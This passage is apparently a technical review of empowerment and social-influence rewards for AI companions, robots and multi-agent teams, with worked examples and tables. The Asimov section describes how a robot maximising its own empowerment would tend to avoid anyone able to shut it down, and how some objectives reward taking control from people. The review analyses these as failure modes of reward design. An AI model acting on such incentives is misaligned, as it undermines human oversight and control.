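The companion's own empowerment matters most when both characters are in danger. In the last scene, one enemy threatened the companion and another threatened the player. If the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first, let the player take the hit, and then killed both enemies. If the player had only one health point left, the same weights led the companion to sacrifice itself to save the player.

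As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the player has 3 bits of empowerment if unhurt, 2 if injured and none if dead. The companion has 3 bits of its own if it escapes, and 1 bit of transfer empowerment while both are alive.

| Situation | Score for escaping first | Score for saving the player and dying |
|---|---|---|
| Delay would injure the player | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Delay would kill the player | 0.6 | 1.5 |
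| Delay would injure the player, and $\alpha_C = 0$ | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In the bottom row, a companion that gives no weight to its own empowerment dies to save the player from an injury, leaving the player to face the remaining enemy alone. Guckelsberger and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from their rule whenever the lookahead is too short to include what the player loses when the companion dies.

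The term for the companion's own empowerment also tended to keep it out of the player's line of fire, because the companion treated every player action as equally likely and so expected the player to shoot it fairly often. To fix this, Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" assumption that removes any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero by killing it. They think that some assumption like this is strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, even though the companion needs no list of the player's goals. They think the adjustment for health mainly saves computation.

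### An alternative to Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics say that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Salge and Polani argue that engineers can't program these laws because words like "harm" are ambiguous, and people often dispute their meaning in court.

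"Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" proposes replacing Asimov's laws with three quantities a robot can calculate. Human empowerment replaces the ban on harm, the robot's own empowerment replaces self-protection, and human-to-robot transfer empowerment replaces obedience. The paper offers these as guidelines for a robot that already has a main task, and doesn't claim that they form a complete ethics.

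In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path. The beam is harmless to the robot, which can block it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them past, and low when the robot stands right next to them and obstructs their movement. The robot has a strong reason to block the beam only when the person is near it. When the robot is far away, it can't affect the person's empowerment within the lookahead, so all of its positions score the same.

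The 2016 rule rewards the game companion for being able to affect what the player senses, while the 2017 proposal rewards the robot for staying where the person can affect what the robot senses. Either rule can keep the robot close to the person, but they have different effects on who is in control.

In another simulation, the robot senses only its own position and shuts down automatically when the person comes too close. The person can therefore stop it by walking towards it, so human-to-robot transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person, at about the shutdown distance. But the robot's own empowerment starts to fall there, because the robot has less control over its position when the person has more. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid anyone who could turn it off. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction partly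 because the robot-to-human direction could reward a robot for taking control away from the person.

Salge and Polani also prefer to measure transfer empowerment from human to robot because the robot can improve that link by changing its own behaviour. When the simulated robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, transfer empowerment was high wherever it had a clear view, even at a distance. A person could learn which movements produce which responses and use those movements as simple gestures. If the link ran from robot to human, some of the influence would pass through the person's reactions, so the score would improve if the person responded more predictably to the robot, which Salge and Polani don't think people should have to do.

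This is still a weak form of obedience, because the calculation rewards any consistent response, whether or not the person wants it. A robot that always moved left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that moved right. The usual open-loop calculation also leaves out reactions within the lookahead, so Salge and Polani suggest that a closed-loop version will be necessary.

Salge and Polani don't settle how to combine the three quantities. A strict order of priority wouldn't work, because nearly every action changes human empowerment at least slightly, so the robot would never consider the other two. A weighted sum requires someone to choose the weights. They conjecture that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would include the other two, since a robot has to remain intact and responsive to be useful later. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or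 let every robot on earth be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's first law forbids the scratch, but losing all robots would reduce human empowerment far more in the long run.

This conjecture is hard to test because calculating empowerment exactly is impractical over long horizons. With a short horizon, a robot could oppose restrictions that benefit people later, such as environmental laws, which Salge and Polani give as an example. Their evidence about helping people comes from simulations. The physical robot they describe maximised its own empowerment, and hand-written code made it follow a person.

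### Turning a companion into an opponent

A designer can turn a companion into an opponent by putting a minus sign in front of the player's empowerment. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) had already given a general rule with a plus or minus sign for every other agent. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) tried the minus sign in an extended version of the dungeon game. The opponent's default weights were 0.5 for its own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, and it looked three actions ahead.

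With these weights and the ability to shoot from a distance, the opponent stayed in its half of an arena and killed the player only when the player entered that half. When Guckelsberger and colleagues lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment and doubled the weight on reducing the player's, it chased the player instead. In an arena surrounded by lava, it stood in the player's way. When it was able to push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

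Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave the opponent the power to heal the player. The opponent still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player whenever death was close. The player survived, but with too little health to get out. A living player gave the opponent something to control, which increased the opponent's own empowerment, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent let the player die.

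In another level, the opponent could step on triggers that fired turrets at the player from a distance. Its transfer empowerment was highest near the triggers for turrets that could hit the player at that moment. It fired the correct turrets as the player walked past, and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. Transfer empowerment had a positive weight in both studies. It made the companion follow the player through a corridor and helped the opponent attack, so an agent that stays able to affect its partner is not necessarily benevolent.

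The formalism is therefore neutral, and a single helpful act doesn't reveal which sign the designer chose, since healing the player served the opponent's purpose. A minus sign can also be meant to help the partner. The 2016 paper on creativity suggests that a drawing program could challenge its user by offering only thick brushes or showing the canvas in shades of grey, much as a teacher sets an exercise. The paper didn't test its predictions, and its rule has no term for what the user learns, so the agent can't use the rule to determine when the exercise should end.

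The opponent study was also qualitative. Like the companion, the opponent assumed that the player chose actions at random, without trying to survive. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as maximising empowerment too, which would make sense in games where progress brings more options.

### Egoistic and altruistic groups

Both game studies have one planning agent and one player, on a grid small enough for exact calculation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin (2026), extends the approach to groups that move continuously. It uses the linear approximation with water-filling and treats everyone else's possible actions as extra noise. In the simplest case, where each agent controls a single quantity, agent $n$'s empowerment is

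$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \left(1 + \frac{S_n}{N_n + I_n}\right)$$

where $S_n$ is the strength of its own effect on what it senses, $N_n$ is ordinary sensor noise and $I_n$ is the disturbance from other agents. With $S_n = 4$ and $N_n = 1$, an undisturbed agent has 1.16 bits. A neighbour that adds a disturbance of 1 reduces this to 0.79.

Each agent's best way of dividing its effort depends on how the others divide theirs. The method therefore updates the agents in turn until none of them could gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Once every agent has an empowerment value, the action rules are simple. An egoistic agent $n$ chooses its action $u_n$ to maximise its own empowerment in the next state, and an altruistic one maximises the empowerment of a chosen agent $m$:

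$$u_n^{\text{ego}} = \arg\max_{u_n} \mathcal{E}_n(f(x,u)) \qquad u_n^{\text{alt}} = \arg\max_{u_n} \mathcal{E}_m(f(x,u))$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows from state $x$ when the agents take the actions $u$. When agent $n$ chooses its action, it assumes that every other agent's action is zero. The 2016 companion, by contrast, averaged over the player's possible next actions. An agent that assumes zero could step into a doorway at the same moment as its partner without foreseeing the collision. The assumption probably does less harm when agents recalculate often, as the pendulums do in these simulations, choosing new actions every hundredth of a second.

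The smaller experiment used two pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn its own pendulum at the hinge and sensed only its own angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and held the other back through the tendon. When they had similar strength, both could end up upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither swung upright when torque was below about 0.5 units.

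Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic and kept the left-hand one egoistic. The left pendulum now got upright over a much larger range of strengths than under egoistic control. The stronger the helper, the weaker the partner could be and still succeed. This is better evidence than the dungeon scenes, because the researchers systematically varied both agents' strength and recorded the outcome each time. But the partner was also trying to maximise its own empowerment, so the helper's aim matched the partner's by design. The experiment can't show whether the same help would suit a partner whose goal was to hang still.

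The larger experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell because each had less control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

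This result depends on what the agents sense. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive flock that moved in one direction. Shah and colleagues' agents sensed only their heading, so they had to be able to turn to preserve their options.

The method can handle large groups partly because agents hardly affect distant agents. In the flock, the average influence between agents in the nearest distance band was about 700 times that in the next, so each agent could ignore most of the others.

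In a version with 100 agents, one was an egoistic leader and the other 99 maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 all moved in the same direction, and the leader moved in the opposite one. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group sacrificing its own freedom of direction so that the leader could be different. The altruistic rule counts only the chosen agent's empowerment, so the other 99 agents' loss of freedom had no effect on their decisions.

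## Is influencing a partner the same as empowering it?

Influencing a partner is not the same as empowering it. An assistant can strongly influence what its partner does while the partner has little control over anything. Two forms of what researchers call social intrinsic motivation reward agents for influence, and both have improved teamwork in simulated games.

### One door and three rewards

Suppose a partner is in a room with one door, which only the assistant can open or shut. At each step the assistant sets the door, then the partner sees it and makes its own move. This partner has a fixed habit of walking out if the door is open and staying put if it is shut.

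In the table below, influence is the mutual information between the assistant's action and the partner's next action, given how the assistant actually behaves. Potential influence is the highest value this could reach under any behavior by the assistant. The partner's empowerment is the channel capacity from its actions to its next position, averaged over the door settings the assistant chooses.

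| What the assistant does | Influence | Potential influence | Partner's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the door off its hinges | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Keeps control and always opens the door | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Opens the door at random, half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Keeps control and never opens the door | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Without a door, the partner can always choose whether to be inside or outside, and nothing it does depends on the assistant. When the assistant opens and shuts the door at random, every move the partner makes depends on the assistant's. Both kinds of influence are then at their maximum, but the partner can choose where to be only half the time.

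Potential influence is also the same whether the assistant always opens the door or never does, because in both cases the partner would react to a change. Actual influence is zero in both cases, because the assistant never varies its behaviour and so the partner has no change to react to. An assistant that maximised either measure would have no reason to prefer the open door to the shut one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes a similar criticism of the influence reward, which an agent receives for affecting others' actions whether or not anyone benefits.

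### The social influence reward

Jaques and colleagues (preprint 2018, published 2019) add a reward for influence to an agent's task reward. At each step the agent receives $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the task reward, $c$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The training program calculates the influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$ as follows.

1. Take the action $a^k$ that $k$ chose, and look up how likely $j$ is to respond with each of its own actions.
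2. Replace $a^k$ with other actions $\tilde a^k$ that $k$ could have taken, keep everything else the same, and look up $j$'s response to each.
3. Average all these responses, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each action. The result is how $j$ would behave, on average, if it ignored $k$.
4. Measure how far $j$'s response to the real action differs from this average:

$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(a^j \mid a^k, s) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(\tilde a^k \mid s)\, p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s) \right)$$

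If there are several other agents, $k$ receives the sum.

Suppose the assistant opens the door a quarter of the time, and the partner tries to leave with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. On average, the partner tries to leave with probability 0.3. Opening the door raises this to 0.9 and earns the assistant 1.15 bits. Shutting it lowers the probability to 0.1 and earns 0.17 bits. The average reward is 0.41 bits, which equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general.

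In this example, the rarer action always gets more reward. An assistant rewarded only for influence would therefore open the door more and more often until it was open half the time. Opening it more often than that would reduce the assistant's reward.

This calculation needs access to $j$'s policy and requires $k$ to act first, so agents that receive the reward can influence only agents that don't. Jaques and colleagues later removed both restrictions by giving each agent a neural network that predicts what the others will do. The agent estimates its influence from these predictions and receives the reward only for influencing agents it can see.

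### What the influence reward achieved

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so a group that picks them too quickly ruins its supply. Each agent gets a point for every apple it collects, so it has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others.

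The main baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another baseline, which let agents see each other's actions but didn't reward influence, also did worse than the influence agents in both games. The table compares the influence agents' final group scores with those of A3C and inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's.

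| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. However, inequity aversion requires agents to see each other's rewards, which the influence reward doesn't.

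A group's score can also be high when one partner gets nothing. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total rose because the others had less competition. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. They also weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher.

The influence seems to have worked by passing on useful information. In one Cleanup run, the only agent with the influence reward moved when going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown. They changed their behaviour because doing so earned them apples.

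Jaques and colleagues make a similar but more general argument about messages. In another version, agents could send each other symbols, and the influence reward applied only to which symbols they chose. Listeners learned how to act from their task reward alone, so they had no reason to respond to a message that didn't help them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, although agents that were better at the game may also have been better at using messages. Jaques and colleagues note that agents might benefit from lying if they met only once.

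The argument depends on the listener being free to ignore the speaker. A partner can't ignore a locked door, so an assistant that controls the door can influence the partner without offering anything useful.

One small test resembles the door example. One agent was trapped in a box, and a second agent could either open the box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Without the influence reward, the second agent never opened the box. With it, the agent opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box both influenced and empowered the trapped agent, whose behaviour changed as soon as its options increased. But the second agent could not close the box again. If it could have, the influence reward might well have encouraged it to close the box as well as open it.

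### Overfitting to familiar partners

Agents that learn together can overfit to their training partners, which means they do well by memorising what those partners usually do. If a listener trains with a speaker that sends it left nine times out of ten, the listener can score well by always going left, but it will fail as soon as the speaker changes its habits. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding agents for staying responsive to each other. They published a revised version, with new tasks and results, as *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022).

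Their reward is a form of transfer empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I(A^j_{t+1};\, A^k_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\omega^k$ is a hypothetical policy for agent $k$, used only to calculate the maximum. Van der Heiden and colleagues measure one agent's potential influence on what another does next, whereas Guckelsberger and colleagues, in their earlier work on game characters, measured potential influence on what the other agent senses. Shutting a door in front of someone who was going to stay inside anyway changes what they see but not what they do, so it counts only under the earlier definition.

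Potential influence has an advantage over actual influence once a team has found a good routine. Actual influence, measured as the mutual information between two agents' actions, can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions. If a speaker says "go" 95% of the time and "stop" 5% of the time, and the listener always obeys, the mutual information is only 0.29 bits. A reward for actual influence would therefore encourage the speaker to say "stop" more often than the task requires. Potential influence, measured as channel capacity, is a full bit however rarely the speaker says "stop", because it depends on how the listener would react.

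To estimate the capacity during training, the 2022 method runs a small imagined experiment for each agent $j$:

1. One network proposes trial actions for the other agents.
2. A learned model predicts what everyone would observe next.
3. Agent $j$'s current policy chooses a response.
4. Another network tries to guess the trial actions from that response.

Better guesses produce a higher estimate. The method adds the estimate to the task reward and also adjusts agent $j$'s policy directly to make the guessing easier, which should make the agent more responsive. According to the published formula, the guessing network also receives the agents' next observations, which may be a flaw. In the communication tasks, these observations include the speaker's message, so the network could guess correctly even if the listener ignored the message.

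### Mixed results from transfer empowerment

The 2022 paper used three tasks in which a speaker guides a listener to one of several landmarks. The simple task has three landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker can use one symbol for each landmark. The challenging task has six landmarks but only five symbols, so giving directions works better. The hard task adds six obstacles, and the listener can't see the landmarks. The table gives the listener's average distance from the target, where lower is better. The baseline is MADDPG, a method that uses every agent's observations during training.

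| Method | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Collision rate, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment helped in the hard task, made little difference in the challenging one and nearly doubled the distance in the simple one. Van der Heiden and colleagues had argued that potential influence wouldn't interfere with finding the best policy, but they concede that the extra reward may have made an easy solution harder to find. Social influence did worst on distance in all three tasks, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because its agents trained separately while the other two methods used centralised training.

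The listener's behaviour in the hard task suggests what the reward changed. The baseline listener never used its option to wait, but the listener with transfer empowerment did, and one of the speaker's symbols came to mean "stop". The speaker's other symbols moved the listener in the four directions almost perfectly.

The 2020 results were more favourable. In the easier speaker–listener task, the listener reached the target in 91% of episodes, about the same as the baseline's 92%. With obstacles and too few symbols, it succeeded in 61% of episodes, compared with 41% for the baseline. In another task, where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, transfer empowerment raised the success rate from 81% to 90%.

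A different reward, joint empowerment, did even better in that task, with a success rate of 96%. It measures the capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state. In van der Heiden and colleagues' third scenario, where three simulated cars share a road, it was the only version of empowerment tested, and it cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. But joint empowerment treats the group as a single agent, so it can be high even if one member has all the control.

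None of these experiments tested the problem that motivated them, because the agents always worked with the partners they had trained with. Both papers leave new partners to future work. A more direct test would change the partner's policy mid-episode, as *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) later did.

### Influence over a partner and influence by a partner

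Transfer empowerment runs from one agent to another, and either agent can be trained to increase it. Jaques and colleagues mainly reward the agent that does the influencing. Van der Heiden and colleagues also train the listener, which raises the score by reacting more reliably to the speaker. In their simulated circle experiment, Fernando and colleagues reward each agent both for influencing the other and for being influenced. They say that Jaques and colleagues' agents, by contrast, get no reward for being influenced. That is true of most of Jaques and colleagues' experiments, but in the first one, the best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the influenced agents.

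Salge and Polani prefer to reward a robot for the person's influence over it. In the door example, that would give the assistant a reason to respond when the partner knocks. If it responds by opening the door, the partner can choose whether to be inside or outside two steps later, and the partner's empowerment returns to 1 bit. But the assistant would get the same reward for responding with a wave through the window. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward for that.

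The results in both lines of research therefore depend heavily on the task reward. In the speaker–listener tasks the whole team shares one reward, and in Cleanup and Harvest each agent earns reward from the apples it collects. The closest thing to an exception is the messaging version of Cleanup, where speakers did best when they chose their symbols for influence alone, but even those agents learned their physical actions from the apple reward. These experiments show that rewarding influence can help agents coordinate on a task they already have, but not that an agent with no task reward would benefit its partner.

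Later versions of the influence reward use the task reward more directly to separate good influence from bad. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies an agent's influence by the reward the influenced agent receives, so an agent is penalized for leading another into a loss. *MAGIC* (2026) predicts how an action will change teammates' situations over several steps and filters the result by whether the team is doing better than expected. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines influence with the value of the influenced agent's action to the team. The *PIMAEX* reward would discourage an assistant from shutting the door on a partner who earns something by leaving. But the assistant would need to know what the partner earns, which a reward for partner empowerment doesn't require.

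### Working with strangers

Researchers now usually study overfitting to partners as *zero-shot coordination*, working with a partner the agent has never met. A common test is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Many methods train the agent with varied partners instead of rewarding influence. Fictitious co-play, for example, uses a pool of partners that learned by playing with copies of themselves, along with earlier, less skilled versions of each partner.

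*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) compared fictitious co-play with HiPT, which adds an influence-based reward to the part of the agent that chooses between skills. Both trained with the same 16 partners. Fictitious co-play scored higher in four of the five kitchens with new simulated partners, and in all five with a model of human players. These results provide no evidence that rewarding influence adds much once the training partners are varied, though they cover only one implementation of an influence reward, and Ahmad and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own.

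Their own method did better than either in every kitchen. Its intrinsic reward has nearly the same formula as the social influence reward, but it measures how much the agent's choice of skill changes the agent's *own* actions. This is meant to give the agent several distinct ways of playing, so that it can pick one that suits its partner. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports similar gains in simulation for a different reward. Both papers also report experiments with people, but neither set of human results is good evidence until somebody explains why the average scores are the same up to rounding when the methods and the numbers of participants differ.

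Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that even a diverse set of training partners often doesn't prepare an agent for new ones. Their method blocks some states during training, which creates virtual versions of the environment where partners behave less well, and they report that it generalises to human partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents trained by fictitious co-play did worse when the test partners came from a different procedure than the training partners. Agents trained with the paper's own partners, which have human-like limits on perception and movement, didn't show this drop. The proper test, a study with human players, is still to come.

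*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) provides the clearest evidence from people, with data from 119 participants in a similar cooking game. Its agent, TALENTS, models its partner's strategy and adapts to it. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents, and people trusted TALENTS more than the weaker of those two. However, the human and the agent share a goal, so we can't tell from a higher team score whether the human had more or less control over the kitchen.

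## Can an agent help by widening its partner's options?

An assistant can help by widening its partner's options, at least in small simulated worlds where extra options bring the partner's goal within reach. The early evidence comes mainly from two methods that use reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to train an assistant that doesn't need to know its partner's goal. Du and colleagues introduced Assistance via Empowerment in 2020, and Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed rewarding the assistant for how much choice its partner has in 2021.

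### Adding empowerment to an ordinary reward

In Assistance via Empowerment, the assistant's reward is

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ the person's. The first term covers whatever the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that can't be negative. The weight sets an exchange rate between bits and ordinary reward. At a weight of 1, the assistant would accept a penalty of up to 0.42 per step to hold open a door that adds 0.42 bits to the person's empowerment.

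The assistant needs the empowerment term at every step of its training, and calculating channel capacity that often is slow. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper substitute, or proxy:

1. Start from the current state and simulate several random sequences of actions.
2. Record the state in which each sequence ends.
3. Calculate the variance of these final states, and use it in place of empowerment.

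The variance of a partner's final states measures how far apart those states are, while empowerment in a deterministic world depends on how many the partner can reach. Variance is used as a proxy because someone with more control can end up in more varied places, but the two measures can rank situations differently. Suppose a partner moves on a line and is equally likely to end at any position it can reach. If it can reach only positions 0 and 10, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If it can reach all ten positions from 1 to 10, the empowerment rises to 3.32 bits but the variance falls to 8.25. An assistant rewarded for variance would therefore favor giving its partner two options over giving it ten.

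Variance also rises with noise. A boat in rough water may end up in many places no matter how its pilot steers, so the proxy would give it a high score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is the same everywhere and weak compared with the effects of actions. They compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum. Both measures were highest with the pendulum upright and low where it had too little energy to swing over the top. They left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

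The proxy was fast enough for an assistant to learn while people flew a simulated lunar lander. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later introduced a method that outperformed the proxy and doesn't need a simulator.

### Freeing a partner boxed in by blocks

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid. A simulated person headed greedily for a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move a block to any adjacent free space. It saw the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it assumed the person could step into any free neighbouring cell.

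In one scenario, the person started in a corner, trapped by two blocks. In the other, they started in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Each scenario had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The main version of empowerment was the logarithm of the number of distinct final states in 1,000 sampled trajectories, and it didn't use the variance proxy.

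The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
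| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Oracle that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the true goal because it was mistaken or uncertain about where the goal was. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Since the person had stopped moving, the assistant received no new evidence about the goal, so it left the block there until time ran out.

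The empowerment assistant doesn't get stuck this way. A block next to the person removes one of their moves, so the assistant gains reward by clearing it, whether or not the goal is underneath. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches from goal inference to empowerment in such cases. The proxy's single failure shows that a bad estimate of empowerment can also leave the goal blocked.

Helping without knowing the goal takes longer. In the centre, people with the empowerment assistant needed nearly twice as many steps as people whose assistant chose correctly between two candidate goals. Inference over every cell averaged even fewer steps, 2.27, but that average excludes the half of trials that failed, which were probably harder.

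The large gap in success rates is convincing for this grid, but the test suits empowerment. A trapped person needs a way out for almost any goal, so the assistant can help a lot without knowing the goal. Du and colleagues chose these scenarios because help matters most when someone is trapped. Empowerment would face a harder test if clearing a path to one goal closed the path to another.

The goal-inference assistant was also fairly simple. In the large-set condition its list included every cell, and therefore the true goal, but it still failed half the time in the centre. An assistant that planned around its uncertainty could have moved the block away to see what the person did next. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in one way of acting on inferred goals, and other forms of goal inference may not share it.

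### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures of choice, each easier to compute than the one before. *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the partner can reach in $n$ steps:

$$DC_n(s) = \left| \{ s' : P(S^L_{t+n} = s' \mid s) > 0 \} \right|$$

Here $S^L_{t+n}$ is the partner's state after $n$ steps; the $L$ stands for "leader", their word for the partner. The count is easy to understand but becomes impractical when there are very many states. It also gives the same weight to a state the partner reaches one time in a million as to one it reaches half the time.

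*Entropic choice* takes these probabilities into account by using the entropy of the partner's later state:

$$EC_n(s) = H(S^L_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Entropic choice can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal when all reachable states are equally likely. A program can estimate entropic choice from samples.

*Immediate choice* covers only the next step and assumes that each action leads to a different state. The entropy of the next state then equals the entropy of the partner's policy, $H(\pi^L(a \mid s))$, so the assistant needs only the probability of each of the partner's actions.

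The earlier empowerment example, a row of three cells with a door at the end, shows how these measures differ. Here the partner chooses at random between moving left, moving right and staying.

| Measure | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, two steps | 3 states | 4 states |
| Entropic choice, two steps | 1.58 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Immediate choice | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

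The door doesn't affect immediate choice because the partner can't get through it in one step. Immediate choice will rise only if the partner's probabilities change or the assistant gives weight to later steps, when the partner may be at the door.

Entropic choice equals empowerment when two conditions hold. First, the world must be deterministic, so that all the variety in the partner's later state comes from its actions. Second, the partner must act in a way that maximizes this variety, because entropic choice depends on the partner's policy. If only the first condition holds, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. If neither holds, the two measures can differ greatly. A passenger on a drifting raft that is equally likely to land on any of four islands has 2 bits of entropic choice but no empowerment.

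The assistant can create the same kind of false variety. Suppose the partner is in a lift and the assistant has the only control panel. If the assistant picks one of four floors at random, the partner's later position has an entropy of 2 bits, although the partner had no say in it. An assistant that maximised this entropy would have a reason to keep moving its partner around. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by conditioning the estimate on the assistant's own actions over the same period:

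$$H(S^L_{t+n} \mid A^A_{t:t+n-1}, s) = H(S^L_{t+n}, A^A_{t:t+n-1} \mid s) - H(A^A_{t:t+n-1} \mid s)$$

Here $A^A_{t:t+n-1}$ is the assistant's sequence of actions. The right-hand side is the variety in the partner's states and the assistant's actions together, minus the variety in the assistant's actions. In the lift, anyone who knows which buttons the assistant pressed also knows the floor, so the conditional entropy is zero. The correction doesn't remove other sources of chance, so the passenger on the raft would still score 2 bits.

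Immediate choice has a different problem, because a partner that knows exactly what it wants acts predictably. If it makes one of four moves 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, its immediate choice is 0.24 bits. If it doesn't know what to do and picks at random, its immediate choice is 2 bits. An agent could therefore earn as much reward by making its partner unsure as by giving it more good options.

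### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested these measures in the two small grids introduced at the start, one with a door and one with a dead end. They trained the partner to go for the apple, then kept its policy fixed while the assistant learned. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. They measured only whether the partner got the apple.

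In the door grid, the assistant learned to hold the door open only when both the horizon and the discount factor were large enough. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

The dead-end grid tests whether an assistant can avoid doing harm, since the partner needs no help there. In this grid, an assistant with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the corridor to the apple.

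A simplified version of the grid shows why. It has a room of three rows and four columns, with a three-cell corridor leading off the middle of a short side and the apple at the corridor's far end. The table gives the number of cells the partner could reach in two situations if the assistant stayed still. In the first, the partner has reached the apple and the assistant is in a far corner of the room. In the second, the assistant is in the first cell of the corridor and the partner is waiting in front of it.

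| Horizon | Partner at the apple | Partner blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 4 |
| 3 steps | 4 | 10 |
| 6 steps | 13 | 12 |
| 12 steps | 14 | 12 |

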